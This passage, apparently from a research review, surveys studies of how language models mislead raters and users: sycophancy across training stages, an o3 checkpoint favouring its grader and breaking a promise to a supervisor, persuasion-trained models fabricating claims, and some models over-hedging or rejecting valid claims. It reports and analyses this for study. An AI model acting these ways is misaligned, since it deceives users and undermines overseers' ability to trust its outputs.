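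These results were less encouraging than those in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), where people working with a model outperformed both the people and the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed that experiment and found that on MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, people who ended up with the right answer had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who ended up with the wrong one. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8.

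They suggest that people may simply have answered when they knew the answer and trusted the model when they didn't. This strategy would beat either the person or the model alone as long as each knew things the other didn't, but it would stop helping once the model knew everything its users knew. The message counts don't prove this explanation, because harder questions would produce both longer conversations and more mistakes. On questions about long reading passages, the number of messages had no clear relation to accuracy, so the explanation may not apply to that half of Bowman and colleagues' result.

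### Explanations that accompany the answer

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested what people should see alongside an answer. High-school graduates judged answers to problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong. One group of 25 people saw only the answers. Each of the other four groups, also of 25, saw one additional thing with each answer, which was either the model's reasoning trace (the text it writes before answering), a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments both for and against it.

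| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues call the last column false trust. They conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The table supports part of this. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by about four points, and the two-sided arguments lowered it by about seven. But the trace raised acceptance of correct answers without changing acceptance of wrong ones, and it separated the two as well as the two-sided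 arguments did. All four kinds of explanation produced less false trust than the answer alone.

Chance alone could also easily cause a ten-point gap between two conditions, because each condition produced only about 100 verdicts on wrong answers. The seven-point improvement fits Recchia and colleagues' finding that arguments for both options helped when the model was wrong, but neither result is strong by itself. Debate experiments, in which two AI systems answer each other's arguments, test this kind of help more fully.

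People were poor judges of what helped them. They rated the one-sided argument helpful 83% of the time and the reasoning trace 56.5% of the time. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers, although only about half were right.

### Errors on difficult questions

Raters could save effort by checking only hard questions if models never failed on easy ones. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Nature, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested whether models meet that condition. They compared successive models in the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on tasks such as addition, anagrams and science questions, and asked people to judge the outputs.

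The early models often avoided questions they couldn't answer. Larger models with more training to follow instructions were right more often, but they also gave plausible wrong answers to questions the earlier models would have avoided. People frequently overlooked these errors on difficult questions. At every level of difficulty, the models made some errors and people didn't reliably catch them. "Less reliable" refers to how well users can predict and notice failures, since average accuracy improved. The models differed in size, data and training at once, so the comparison can't show that human feedback caused the change.

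Later work covers newer models only indirectly. Among the 106 models in Fradkin and colleagues' data, those with better benchmark scores also gave more accurate answers on average, according to the AI judge. But differences between models explained only 9% of the variation in accuracy, and the rest was between answers from the same model. A model's overall quality is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular answer is right. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who saw only DeepSeek R1's answers accepted more than half of the wrong ones. The researchers deliberately selected answers so that half were wrong, so this result measures how well people noticed errors, not how often the model made them.

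### Lack of knowledge, lack of time and bias

Expertise should help most when raters' errors come from a lack of knowledge. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who saw only the answer judged it correctly 80% of the time when they said they already knew the solution, and 46.7% of the time when they said they couldn't solve the problem. The first group was small, and people may misjudge what they know, but the gap is large. Recchia and colleagues found no significant benefit from professional experience in law or medicine, but this is weak evidence against expertise because few participants had such experience and each profession was relevant to only some of the questions.

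Experts can't supply a correct answer if they disagree about what counts as one. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), Jafari, Rust and colleagues asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI responses to mental health prompts. Their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect, below the common minimum of 0.40. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. In interviews, each explained a consistent approach. One put safety first and another prioritized the patient's continued engagement, so averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings would produce a reward that none of them endorsed.

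Lack of time is easier to fix, at least in principle. Hosking and colleagues paid raters £0.60 to check a pair of answers for errors, at a median rate of more than £13 an hour, which implies less than three minutes per pair. That left little time to look facts up, as the instructions suggested. But more time helps only if raters use it to look for mistakes. Recchia and colleagues' freelancers had 20 minutes per question and still did no better than they would have by copying the model's answers.

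Neither expertise nor money clearly reduces raters' bias towards agreement, a confident style or the machine's answer. In their first study, Recchia and colleagues offered some participants a £6 bonus and saw no significant effect, but the bonus depended on whether another AI system improved by imitating the participants' questioning, so it rewarded careful checking only indirectly. Partway through the second study, they introduced a bonus of $15 for each correct answer. People without the research list scored 74% both before and after the change. Those with the list went from 72% to 75%, but the instructions had also changed, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pay.

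A bonus for accuracy can encourage raters to defer to the model. With a $15 bonus for each correct answer, a rater who did no research and copied the answers of a model that is right 75% of the time would earn an average of $11.25 per question, while one who researched every question and reached 74% accuracy would earn $11.10. To make checking worthwhile, developers would have to pay more for catching an error than for agreeing with a correct answer, or include more wrong answers among the items that raters check.

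## Agreement with users and graders across model sizes and training stages

Raters tend to favour answers that match the user's views, as Sharma and colleagues found, so many researchers blame sycophancy on preference training. But a model could also learn it earlier, from web text in pretraining or from example conversations in supervised fine-tuning. Some developers of open models publish a checkpoint from each stage, which lets researchers test when sycophancy appears. Their results differ, partly because they test different kinds of agreement.

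### Early results on opinions

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer and colleagues, 2022) described a user and the user's views to a model, then asked it a question about politics, philosophy or research on language processing. Larger models, up to 52 billion parameters, agreed with the user more often, and RLHF did not remove the tendency. Later accounts differ on whether RLHF increased it. *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes an increase in some cases, while *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) describes no change.

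Wei and colleagues ran the same three tests on Google's PaLM models. Going from 8 to 62 billion parameters raised the share of answers that matched the user's view by 19.8 percentage points, and going to 540 billion added another 10.0. They weren't sure why, but suggested that larger models may be better at working out which option fits the user's view. Instruction tuning, supervised training on tasks with written instructions, raised the smallest model's share by 26.0 points. This step used no human preferences, so a reward for pleasing raters can't explain the increase.

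The instruction-tuned models also agreed with obvious falsehoods. When asked directly, all but the smallest almost always rejected claims such as 1 + 1 = 956446, but they tended to accept them when the user was a mathematics professor who agreed with the claims.

In the same year, the blogger nostalgebraist reran the questions about language research on OpenAI's base models, which had only been pretrained. The base models showed little or no sycophancy at any size, and only later instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with users. The growth in sycophancy seen in PaLM is therefore not a general effect of size.

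How sycophantic ChatGPT appears depends heavily on the test. Wei and colleagues found no significant sycophancy in preliminary experiments. But Wang, Yue and Sun (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Defend Its Belief in Truth?*, found that it abandoned correct solutions when a user objected, often with absurd arguments. Depending on the benchmark, this happened on 22% to over 70% of the problems it had solved.

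### How firmly a model holds its answer

Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints from five lineages of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without an added sentence, such as "I think the answer is B", and read the probability the model gave to each letter. This let them separate how firmly the model held its answer from how far the suggestion moved it:

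$$\text{push} = \log\frac{p_0(\text{own answer})}{p_0(\text{suggested answer})} - \log\frac{p_s(\text{own answer})}{p_s(\text{suggested answer})}$$

Here $p_0$ is the probability without the suggestion and $p_s$ is the probability with it. The first logarithm is the model's original lead, and the model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as this lead.

Suppose a model gives its own answer a 70% chance and the suggested answer, B, a 10% chance, so it favours its own answer by 7 to 1. If the suggestion changes these chances to 30% and 60%, it divides the odds by 14, a push of about 2.6 in natural log-odds, and the model switches to B. A model that starts at 98% and 1% would still favour its own answer by 7 to 1 after the same push.

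Post-training, meaning everything after pretraining, made the typical lead two to twenty times as large, usually with little change in accuracy. Suggestions pushed the released models at least as far as they pushed the base models, but changed fewer of their answers. Counting only changed answers would therefore make post-training appear to reduce sycophancy. The larger leads also make wrong answers harder to correct. According to Yao and colleagues' summary, *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) studied six model families and likewise found that instruction tuning mainly makes models hold their answers more firmly.

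Base models already responded more to some sources than to others. For example, a professor's claim influenced them more than a claim from a stranger described as almost always wrong. Yao and colleagues chose ten such comparisons and checked them across lineages and datasets. The direction was the same in the base and released models in 196 of 200 cases.

Much of this apparent deference may come from seeing the letter mentioned. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" does not endorse B, but it had between half and all of the effect of the professor's claim. In base models, an endorsement from the professor or the user added only about one unit of log-odds to the effect of a bare mention. Post-training raised this added effect to between two and four units in three lineages and hardly changed it in models built on Llama-3.1.

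### Objections after the model has answered

Yao and colleagues also let each model answer first and then replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The three base models they could test mostly kept their correct answers, except on a set of two-option questions. Every post-trained checkpoint abandoned correct answers more often than its base model. On the fifth of questions where they were least firm, released models dropped the correct answer more than half the time. On the fifth where they were firmest, they dropped it between 6% and 52% of the time.

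Naming another answer had a stronger effect. When the user replied "I think the answer is B", post-trained models switched away from 61% to 100% of their correct answers. The same sentence changed only 12% to 52% of them when it came before the question. OLMo-2 switched on all the answers it was most confident in. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a model that treated the user's opinion as evidence would switch less often when it was more confident.

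Base models also gave way under the stronger pressure of an objection that named an alternative answer. Llama-3.1's base model switched about half the time, regardless of how firm its original answer was. The evidence that post-training makes models give way is therefore stronger for bare objections than for objections that name an alternative. Preference training had no consistent effect. Tülu-3 gave way to bare objections most often after supervised fine-tuning and less often after DPO, while OLMo-2 gave way more often after each stage.

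### Why the stage-by-stage studies disagree

Two other teams tested successive checkpoints of the same open model, OLMo 3 7B, and reached different conclusions about preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) argues that it plays a minor part. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found that it more than doubled the rate at which the model gave up correct answers.

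| Test of OLMo 3 7B | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer after rebuttals (Yang and colleagues) | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Agrees with the user's opinion (Yang and colleagues) | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Protects the user's self-image when giving advice (Yang and colleagues) | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
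| Gives up a correct answer after a short objection (Blank and colleagues) | not tested | 12% | 32% | little change |

Yang and colleagues challenged answers to mathematics and medical questions with four increasingly forceful kinds of rebuttal, the most forceful of which cited sources. Blank and colleagues used short challenges such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake", only on questions that every model in the study had answered correctly. Strong rebuttals already overturned most answers before preference training, which may have made any difference after training harder to detect.

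Across three models and three benchmarks, Yang and colleagues found that preference training raised sycophancy in four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. They attributed more of the sycophancy to supervised fine-tuning, partly because it used 7 to 43 times as many examples. But the number of examples doesn't measure their effect, and in all three models the preferred answers activated an internal signal of sycophancy more strongly than the rejected ones. Other AI models, which had themselves been through preference training, wrote much of the fine-tuning data, so preference training may also have contributed indirectly.

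Blank and colleagues traced the rise in OLMo 3 to the models that wrote its preference pairs. In about half of the pairs, the preferred answer came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from Qwen3-0.6B. The larger Qwen model gave way to objections 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. When the researchers trained 15 new versions on answers from different pairs of models, the log-ratio of the two models' rates of giving way explained 76% of the variation in the trained versions' rates. Training only on the Qwen pairs produced a rate of 35%, and swapping the preferred and rejected answers reduced it to 0.6%.

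The preference pairs contained no visible examples of a model giving in to a user, so a developer could have read them without noticing a problem. Tülu-3's official preference training slightly reduced this behaviour, but the rate more than doubled when the team used the same two Qwen models to rewrite Tülu-3's pairs. Preference training can therefore increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on which models wrote the answers.

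*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven kinds of misleading cue, including a user's suggested answer and wrongly labelled examples. Four of five base models followed the cues in under 8% of usable cases, compared with 32% to 65% for their released versions. In OLMo-2, the rate rose from 5.3% to 57.7% at supervised fine-tuning. The researchers conclude that post-training largely creates this weakness.

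Yao and colleagues' separation of push from firmness doesn't fully reconcile this result with theirs, although they say it reconciles the two. In their tests, base models switched to a suggested answer more often than released models did. In Gupta and colleagues' data, Llama-3.1's base model took the user's wrong suggestion in 2 of 412 usable cases, compared with 896 of 2,648 for the released model. A case was usable only if the model answered correctly without the cue and, with the cue, either kept its answer or took the suggested one. Base models produced far fewer such cases, so the comparison leaves out much of their behaviour. Chat formatting is a less likely explanation for the disagreement, since Yao and colleagues found it made little difference.

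The fifth base model, Qwen2.5, followed the cues in 54% of usable cases, while its released version followed them in only 24%. This result may be due to Qwen2.5's pretraining data, which its developers had filtered and partly written using instruction-tuned models. A base model may therefore already have learned something from an assistant.

*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) measured sycophancy in 741 checkpoints from 30 model lineages. Huang and Cai inserted a moral verdict into the conversation as if the model had given it, then had the user disagree. At the end of OLMo 3's first pretraining stage, the user's opinion raised the chance of a reversal by 24 points more than a neutral message did. After another 2,000 steps on data that included instructions, the gap was 59 points. Most lineages gave way to users before post-training, which changed the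 effect by a median of 11 points, up or down.

Huang and Cai also saw base models give way to bare objections. Yao and colleagues mostly did not, though two-option questions were the exception. The number of options may therefore explain part of the difference, since Huang and Cai allowed only two verdicts and an objection to one implied the other.

*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) tested smaller base models, with 3 to 4 billion parameters. According to Yao and colleagues, these models abandoned their answers about half the time under a bare challenge. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) took a pattern of internal activity associated with sycophancy from early pretraining checkpoints of OLMo 3 and added it to the released model. The model's answers became more sycophantic,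 although the effect was not significant for every checkpoint. This shows that pretraining can create a usable representation of sycophancy. However, a base model may have that representation without acting on it.

Average rates can also hide differences between closely related models. In one of Huang and Cai's cases, a person puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. When the user disagreed, the chance that Hermes-3 would reverse its verdict rose from 12% to 94%. For Meta's own release, built on the same Llama base, the chance rose from 49% to 60%. Testing one model is therefore a poor way to find the questions on which a closely related model will change its answer when a user disagrees.

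### Larger models

Yao and colleagues found that sycophancy toward factual suggestions did not generally rise with model size. The user's opinion shifted Llama-3.1's answers by 2 to 4 units of log-odds at both 8 and 70 billion parameters, and the effect also changed little across Qwen2.5 base models from 7 to 72 billion. Larger models gave a professor's opinion more weight relative to the user's. The larger released Qwen models also heavily discounted the opinion of a stranger described as nearly always wrong, while the smallest barely did.

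Results conflict on whether larger models are more likely to hold their position when a user objects. Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025) introduced SYCON Bench in *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* to measure how soon and how often a model changes its position under repeated pressure. Across 17 models, alignment tuning increased sycophancy, while larger size and training to reason strengthened resistance to it. Blank and colleagues challenged models only once and found that larger models often gave way more. Neither result supports a general rule about size. The increase in sycophancy with size that Wei and colleagues found concerned opinions on questions with no correct answer.

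Most of these models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, but Chang (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment*, reports that even frontier models often withdrew correct rejections of flawed causal claims when challenged. In the same study, however, Claude 3.5 Haiku rejected 60% of valid claims about associations, and GPT-5.2 avoided a definite verdict on 92% of counterfactual cases. Both models are now old, but their results show that a low rate of agreement with false claims can come from excessive doubt or hedging.

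### Following what the grader wants

A model might also learn to do whatever it believes will earn a high score, even when the user wants something else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four checkpoints from one training run of OpenAI's o3. The run used reinforcement learning to improve capabilities and included no safety training, so the checkpoints differ from the o3 that OpenAI released.

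The researchers wrote thousands of synthetic memos, articles and other documents, and fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on opposite versions. In the first version, the automatic grader prefers double quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones. In the second, the grader prefers single and the leadership prefers double. If the copy trained on the first version uses double quotation marks more often than the other copy, the model gives the grader more weight than the leadership. The documents give the two opposing preferences because a model trained only on the grader's preference might generalize it to everyone else.

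They trained these beliefs into the model because it might have recognised a preference stated in the prompt as a test. To check the method, they trained three versions of another model, one to please the grader, one the user and one OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right target in most tests, but the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests.

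Across 14 coding tests, later o3 checkpoints sided with the grader more often over users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Their choices between parties other than the grader changed much less. The trend was clear in two of the four main tests and mixed in the other two.

The team then ran a higher-stakes test in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often the model broke the promise after training on each set of documents.

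| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it learned from any of these documents. Teaching it that the grader rewarded honesty caused the large change. Its good behaviour in that condition may therefore have depended on what it had been taught would score well.

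Satisfying a grader differs from sycophancy because it can mean going against the user. In one transcript, a user asked for an odd number, but data attached to the prompt showed that the grader rewarded even ones, and the model chose to satisfy the grader. The two tendencies would be hard to tell apart in a model trained on users' own ratings, since the user would also be the grader.

Reward-seeking also differs from the behavior of the robot hand, which could learn to block the camera without representing the evaluators. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking only if its beliefs about the grader affect what it does. A model that acted on its beliefs about human raters could aim for errors it expected them to miss. The o3 experiment doesn't show this, because the grader in its documents was an automatic code grader.

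### Sycophancy when nobody is fooled

OLMo 3 became more sycophantic when trained on preference pairs that no human had judged. A fixed rule marked the larger model's answer as better in the Qwen pairs, and an AI model chose the better answer in most of the other pairs. An AI also judged Tülu-3's pairs. The changes in these models during preference training are therefore weak evidence of how human approval affects training, and a rise in sycophancy doesn't prove that anyone accepted a wrong answer by mistake.

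Human raters can also reward agreement knowingly. A user whose false belief the model repeats was already mistaken before the model replied. The reply may strengthen that belief, but a sycophancy score records only what the model said.

Models can also fool people without agreeing with them. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the raters stated no view for the model to adopt, but they accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained. To connect sycophancy with deception of raters, researchers would need to record raters' beliefs before showing them answers, then compare how often raters accept wrong answers that match those beliefs and wrong answers that contradict them.

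## What makes models persuasive and how persuasion relates to accuracy

Persuasion trials record what people believe before and after they talk to a model, so they measure changes in belief, which sycophancy scores do not. Researchers usually tell the model which position to argue for, then compare participants' shift in opinion with that of a control group. The largest trials concern political issues, which often have no correct answer. Smaller trials use quiz questions and can show how often a model persuades people to choose right or wrong answers.

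### Model size, persuasion training and prompts

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Several of the researchers worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model for about nine minutes, and rated it again. On average across conditions, the model moved opinion 9.4 points towards its assigned position, relative to the control group.

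The researchers gave open models of different sizes the same conversational training to isolate the effect of size. Ten times as much pretraining compute made these models 1.8 points more persuasive. Size had no reliable effect among commercial models, which each company trains in its own way. The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points, compared with 8.6 for the August 2024 version and 10.5 for GPT-4.5, which is thought to be considerably larger.

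Telling the model about a participant's initial views, and in some experiments their age, gender and politics, added only 0.4 points. The best of several prompting strategies, telling the model to present many facts and pieces of evidence, added 2.3 points over a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to the participant's moral values did worse than the plain instruction.

The researchers also tried two kinds of persuasion training. Fine-tuning open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations produced no clear gain. The second method used a reward model, a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a participant's opinion would change, given the dialogue so far. At each turn the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted effect. This is best-of-N sampling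 with predicted opinion change as the reward. It made the open models 2.3 points more persuasive, and a Llama model with 8 billion parameters went from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points, perhaps because their drafts varied less.

### More claims and less accurate ones

The researchers had another AI model check 466,769 of the claims made in these conversations against the web. Its accuracy scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of claims accurate overall, but most changes that made models more persuasive lowered that share.

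| Change | Persuasion (points) | Share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing replies with the reward model (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.3, not significant | +4.9 |
| Prompting for facts and evidence | +2.3 | −10 to −16 in the most persuasive models |
| March 2025 GPT-4o instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |

Persuasion and accuracy don't always pull apart. Among the open models with identical training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate.

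False claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion either. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The number of claims predicted persuasion much better, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. In the most persuasive conditions, models made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, of which 16.0% were inaccurate. People in those conditions therefore received roughly three times as many accurate claims as average and seven times as many inaccurate ones.

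*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly how the volume of information affects persuasion. The study compared AI models with several groups of people, including 56 elite competitive debaters who had prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. The models out-persuaded the debaters by 4.6 points. When the researchers limited a model to messages of about 50 words, sent at human speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against the AI.

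The participants were poor at noticing errors. Their sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. Accurate and inaccurate claims were also about equally associated with persuasion.

Using more facts doesn't make every model more persuasive, though. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) gave newer models the same kind of evidence-heavy prompt and measured the share of people who changed sides. The prompt raised the effect of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 17.4 to 20.3 percentage points but cut that of GPT-5 from 20.4 to 11.0. Across the study's conversations, heavier use of sources and numbers had no clear association with opinion change.

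### Reinforcement learning on belief change

Choosing the best of 12 drafts applies fairly little optimization pressure. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models with reinforcement learning instead. Each model played the prosecutor in historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. It had a fixed list of evidence and three turns to convince an AI juror, and it was rewarded almost entirely for raising the juror's stated probability of conviction.

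Over 100 steps of training, the 4-billion-parameter model's average gain with a juror who started at 10% rose from 49 to 86 percentage points, and the number of claims with no basis in the evidence rose from about one per case to more than six. The trained model also made up more claims when selling a house or giving nutrition advice, tasks it had not trained on. Later checkpoints were worse at recognising a given fabrication when asked about it directly, so some of the false claims may have been mistakes rather than lies.

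Logical argument and fabrication were both associated with larger gains, and the reward did not distinguish between them. Combining guidance on acceptable strategies, a few honest examples and a penalty for misleading tactics gave the best compromise between persuasion and honesty.

This effect on accuracy is far larger than the 2.2-point fall under reply selection, but the tasks and models differ, so optimization pressure may explain only part of the gap. No people took part, and the same AI model played the juror and counted the fabrications, so it may have missed those it found convincing.

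### Steering people towards right and wrong answers

None of this shows whether people end up with more false beliefs. Testing this requires questions with known answers and a persuader who argues sometimes for the right answer and sometimes for the wrong one. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) proposes such a comparison as a standard evaluation, and Liu, Salvi and colleagues had already run one in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025).

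In the main study, 888 people took a quiz of ten two-option questions and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, and others chatted with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for persuading them. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer. A follow-up study tested DeepSeek v3 on a partly different set of questions. The table shows how accuracy differed from that of people who took the quiz alone.

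| Persuader | Arguing for the right answer | Arguing for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Paid people | +7.8 points | −7.8 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +12.2 points | −15.1 points |
| DeepSeek v3 | +8.3 points | −17.5 points |

People working alone got 70.2% of the questions right, so Claude could raise their accuracy by at most about 30 percentage points but lower it by as much as 70. This difference makes Claude seem better at misleading people than at helping them. It prevented about two fifths of the mistakes people would have made, and led them to answer wrongly about a fifth of the questions they would have got right.

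Whether such a persuader does harm depends on how often it is right. On these figures, listening to Claude would leave people's accuracy unchanged if Claude argued for the right answer about 55% of the time. If it did so 90% of the time, people would score about 80%, better than they did alone but worse than if they had copied Claude's answer every time. The actual result would probably differ, because people who saw fewer arguments for wrong answers would trust Claude more.

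Claude's advantage over human persuaders began at about 13 points and shrank by about one point per question, mostly because people became less willing to accept the wrong answers it argued for. Quiz takers who had confidently rejected one of its wrong arguments later followed it 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. But some of these people may have been more sceptical from the start.

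### Track records and feedback

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students answered two-option questions, mostly about physics and probability, and then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's answer.

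When students saw the correct answer after each conversation, the model won the fifth argument 95% of the time if it had been right in all four earlier conversations and 61% if it had been wrong in all four. In a second experiment, without this feedback, the figures were 90% and 89%.

Those final questions were the ones students felt least sure about. In a third experiment, Jones and colleagues had the model argue against the correct answer each student was most confident in. With feedback, a model with a perfect record persuaded 67% of students to abandon that answer, compared with 21% for a model that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the difference was not significant. People who have seen that a model is usually right are therefore more likely to accept its occasional wrong answers.

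### When persuasion helps the judge

The same experiment shows why a persuasive model can still help a judge. In some conversations, Jones and colleagues replaced the discussion with a message that only stated which answer was correct. The table shows how often, in the first four rounds, students without feedback switched to the model's answer when it disagreed with theirs.

| | Model's answer was right | Model's answer was wrong |
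|---|---|---|
| Bare message | 25% | 32% |
| Conversation | 81% | 48% |

Conversation raised acceptance of right answers by 56 points and of wrong answers by 16. Students who heard the argument could tell good advice from bad fairly well, but those who read the bare message had no way to do so. An argument gives the judge steps to check, and an argument for a wrong answer has to contain a mistake or leave something out. Measuring only how often the model persuaded students would have shown a large rise in persuasion, but not that it mostly corrected mistakes.

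This analysis was exploratory, and the benefit seems to depend on what people already know. On the questions students were least sure about, Jones and colleagues found that the model was as persuasive for false answers as for true ones. In a fourth experiment, on questions people felt confident about, GPT-5 won 78% of arguments when arguing for the truth and 63% when arguing for falsehoods. Human persuaders won 65% and 33%, so people were more likely to resist a falsehood when a human argued for it than when the model did.

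Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, also found no average persuasive advantage for the truth. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and GPT-4o argued for or against it. A version without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when arguing against, a difference that could be due to chance. Large shifts were more common towards the truth, with belief moving by at least 40 points in 16% of those who heard the case against the theory and 7% of those who heard the case for it.

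The researchers then told the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate information. Its arguments for conspiracy theories raised belief by 4.6 points, down from 11.9, while its arguments against them worked about as well as before. The remaining effect came partly from true statements chosen or arranged to mislead. Even the conversations whose claims were most accurate raised belief in the theory. Similarly, Wen and colleagues' reading model misled a rater with a genuine quotation.

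### Lasting effects and newer models

The effects of persuasion partly fade with time. In Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' trials, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted people again after five to ten months, an effect of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. Corrections work faster than waiting. In Costello and colleagues' study, a second conversation that rebutted the false claims left people believing the conspiracy less than they had at the start. But someone has to know which claims were false, and an approved training label stays in the data even if the rater later has doubts.

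Two comparisons suggest that newer models are more persuasive, though neither tested old and new models on the same group of people. Chen and colleagues found that four models from 2025 all beat a real campaign advertisement about immigration, moving 20.3% of people on average against the advertisement's 13.5%, whereas an earlier study had found no difference between Claude 3.5 and such advertisements. In Costello and colleagues' last experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in conspiracies by 23.2 points and Grok 4 by 20.9, compared with 11.9 for GPT-4o in a separate sample.

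More capable models can also decline to mislead. When told to promote a conspiracy, GPT-5.2 argued against it 62.5% of the time and refused another 15.6% of the time. Belief in the conspiracy fell by an average of 14.0 points. How a model uses its persuasive ability depends on its training as well as its strength. These instructions also openly called for deception, which ordinary approval training never does.

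*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's evaluation of its own model, Gemini 3 Pro. The study included 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India, and covered conversations about public policy, finance and health. The researchers counted manipulative tactics in the model's messages and separately measured changes in people's beliefs and choices. They found that the model could change both, but how often it used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how often it succeeded. Scanning a model's answers for manipulative language would therefore tell a developer little about how many people those answers mislead. Results also varied by country and subject.

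### From persuasion trials to raters

The political trials can't provide a false positive rate, because a changed view on the minimum wage is neither correct nor incorrect. They also probably overstate how much a single answer sways a rater. The models were told to persuade and could respond to each objection, whereas raters usually read a finished answer. In Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' trials, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a written message from the same model.

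Raters may also have better defences. Their task is to decide whether an answer is correct, and many can run a program or look up a fact. Liu and colleagues barred their quiz takers from searching the web, as did Jones and colleagues. Pay is a limited defence, since Claude misled Liu and colleagues' quiz takers even though they lost money on every wrong answer.

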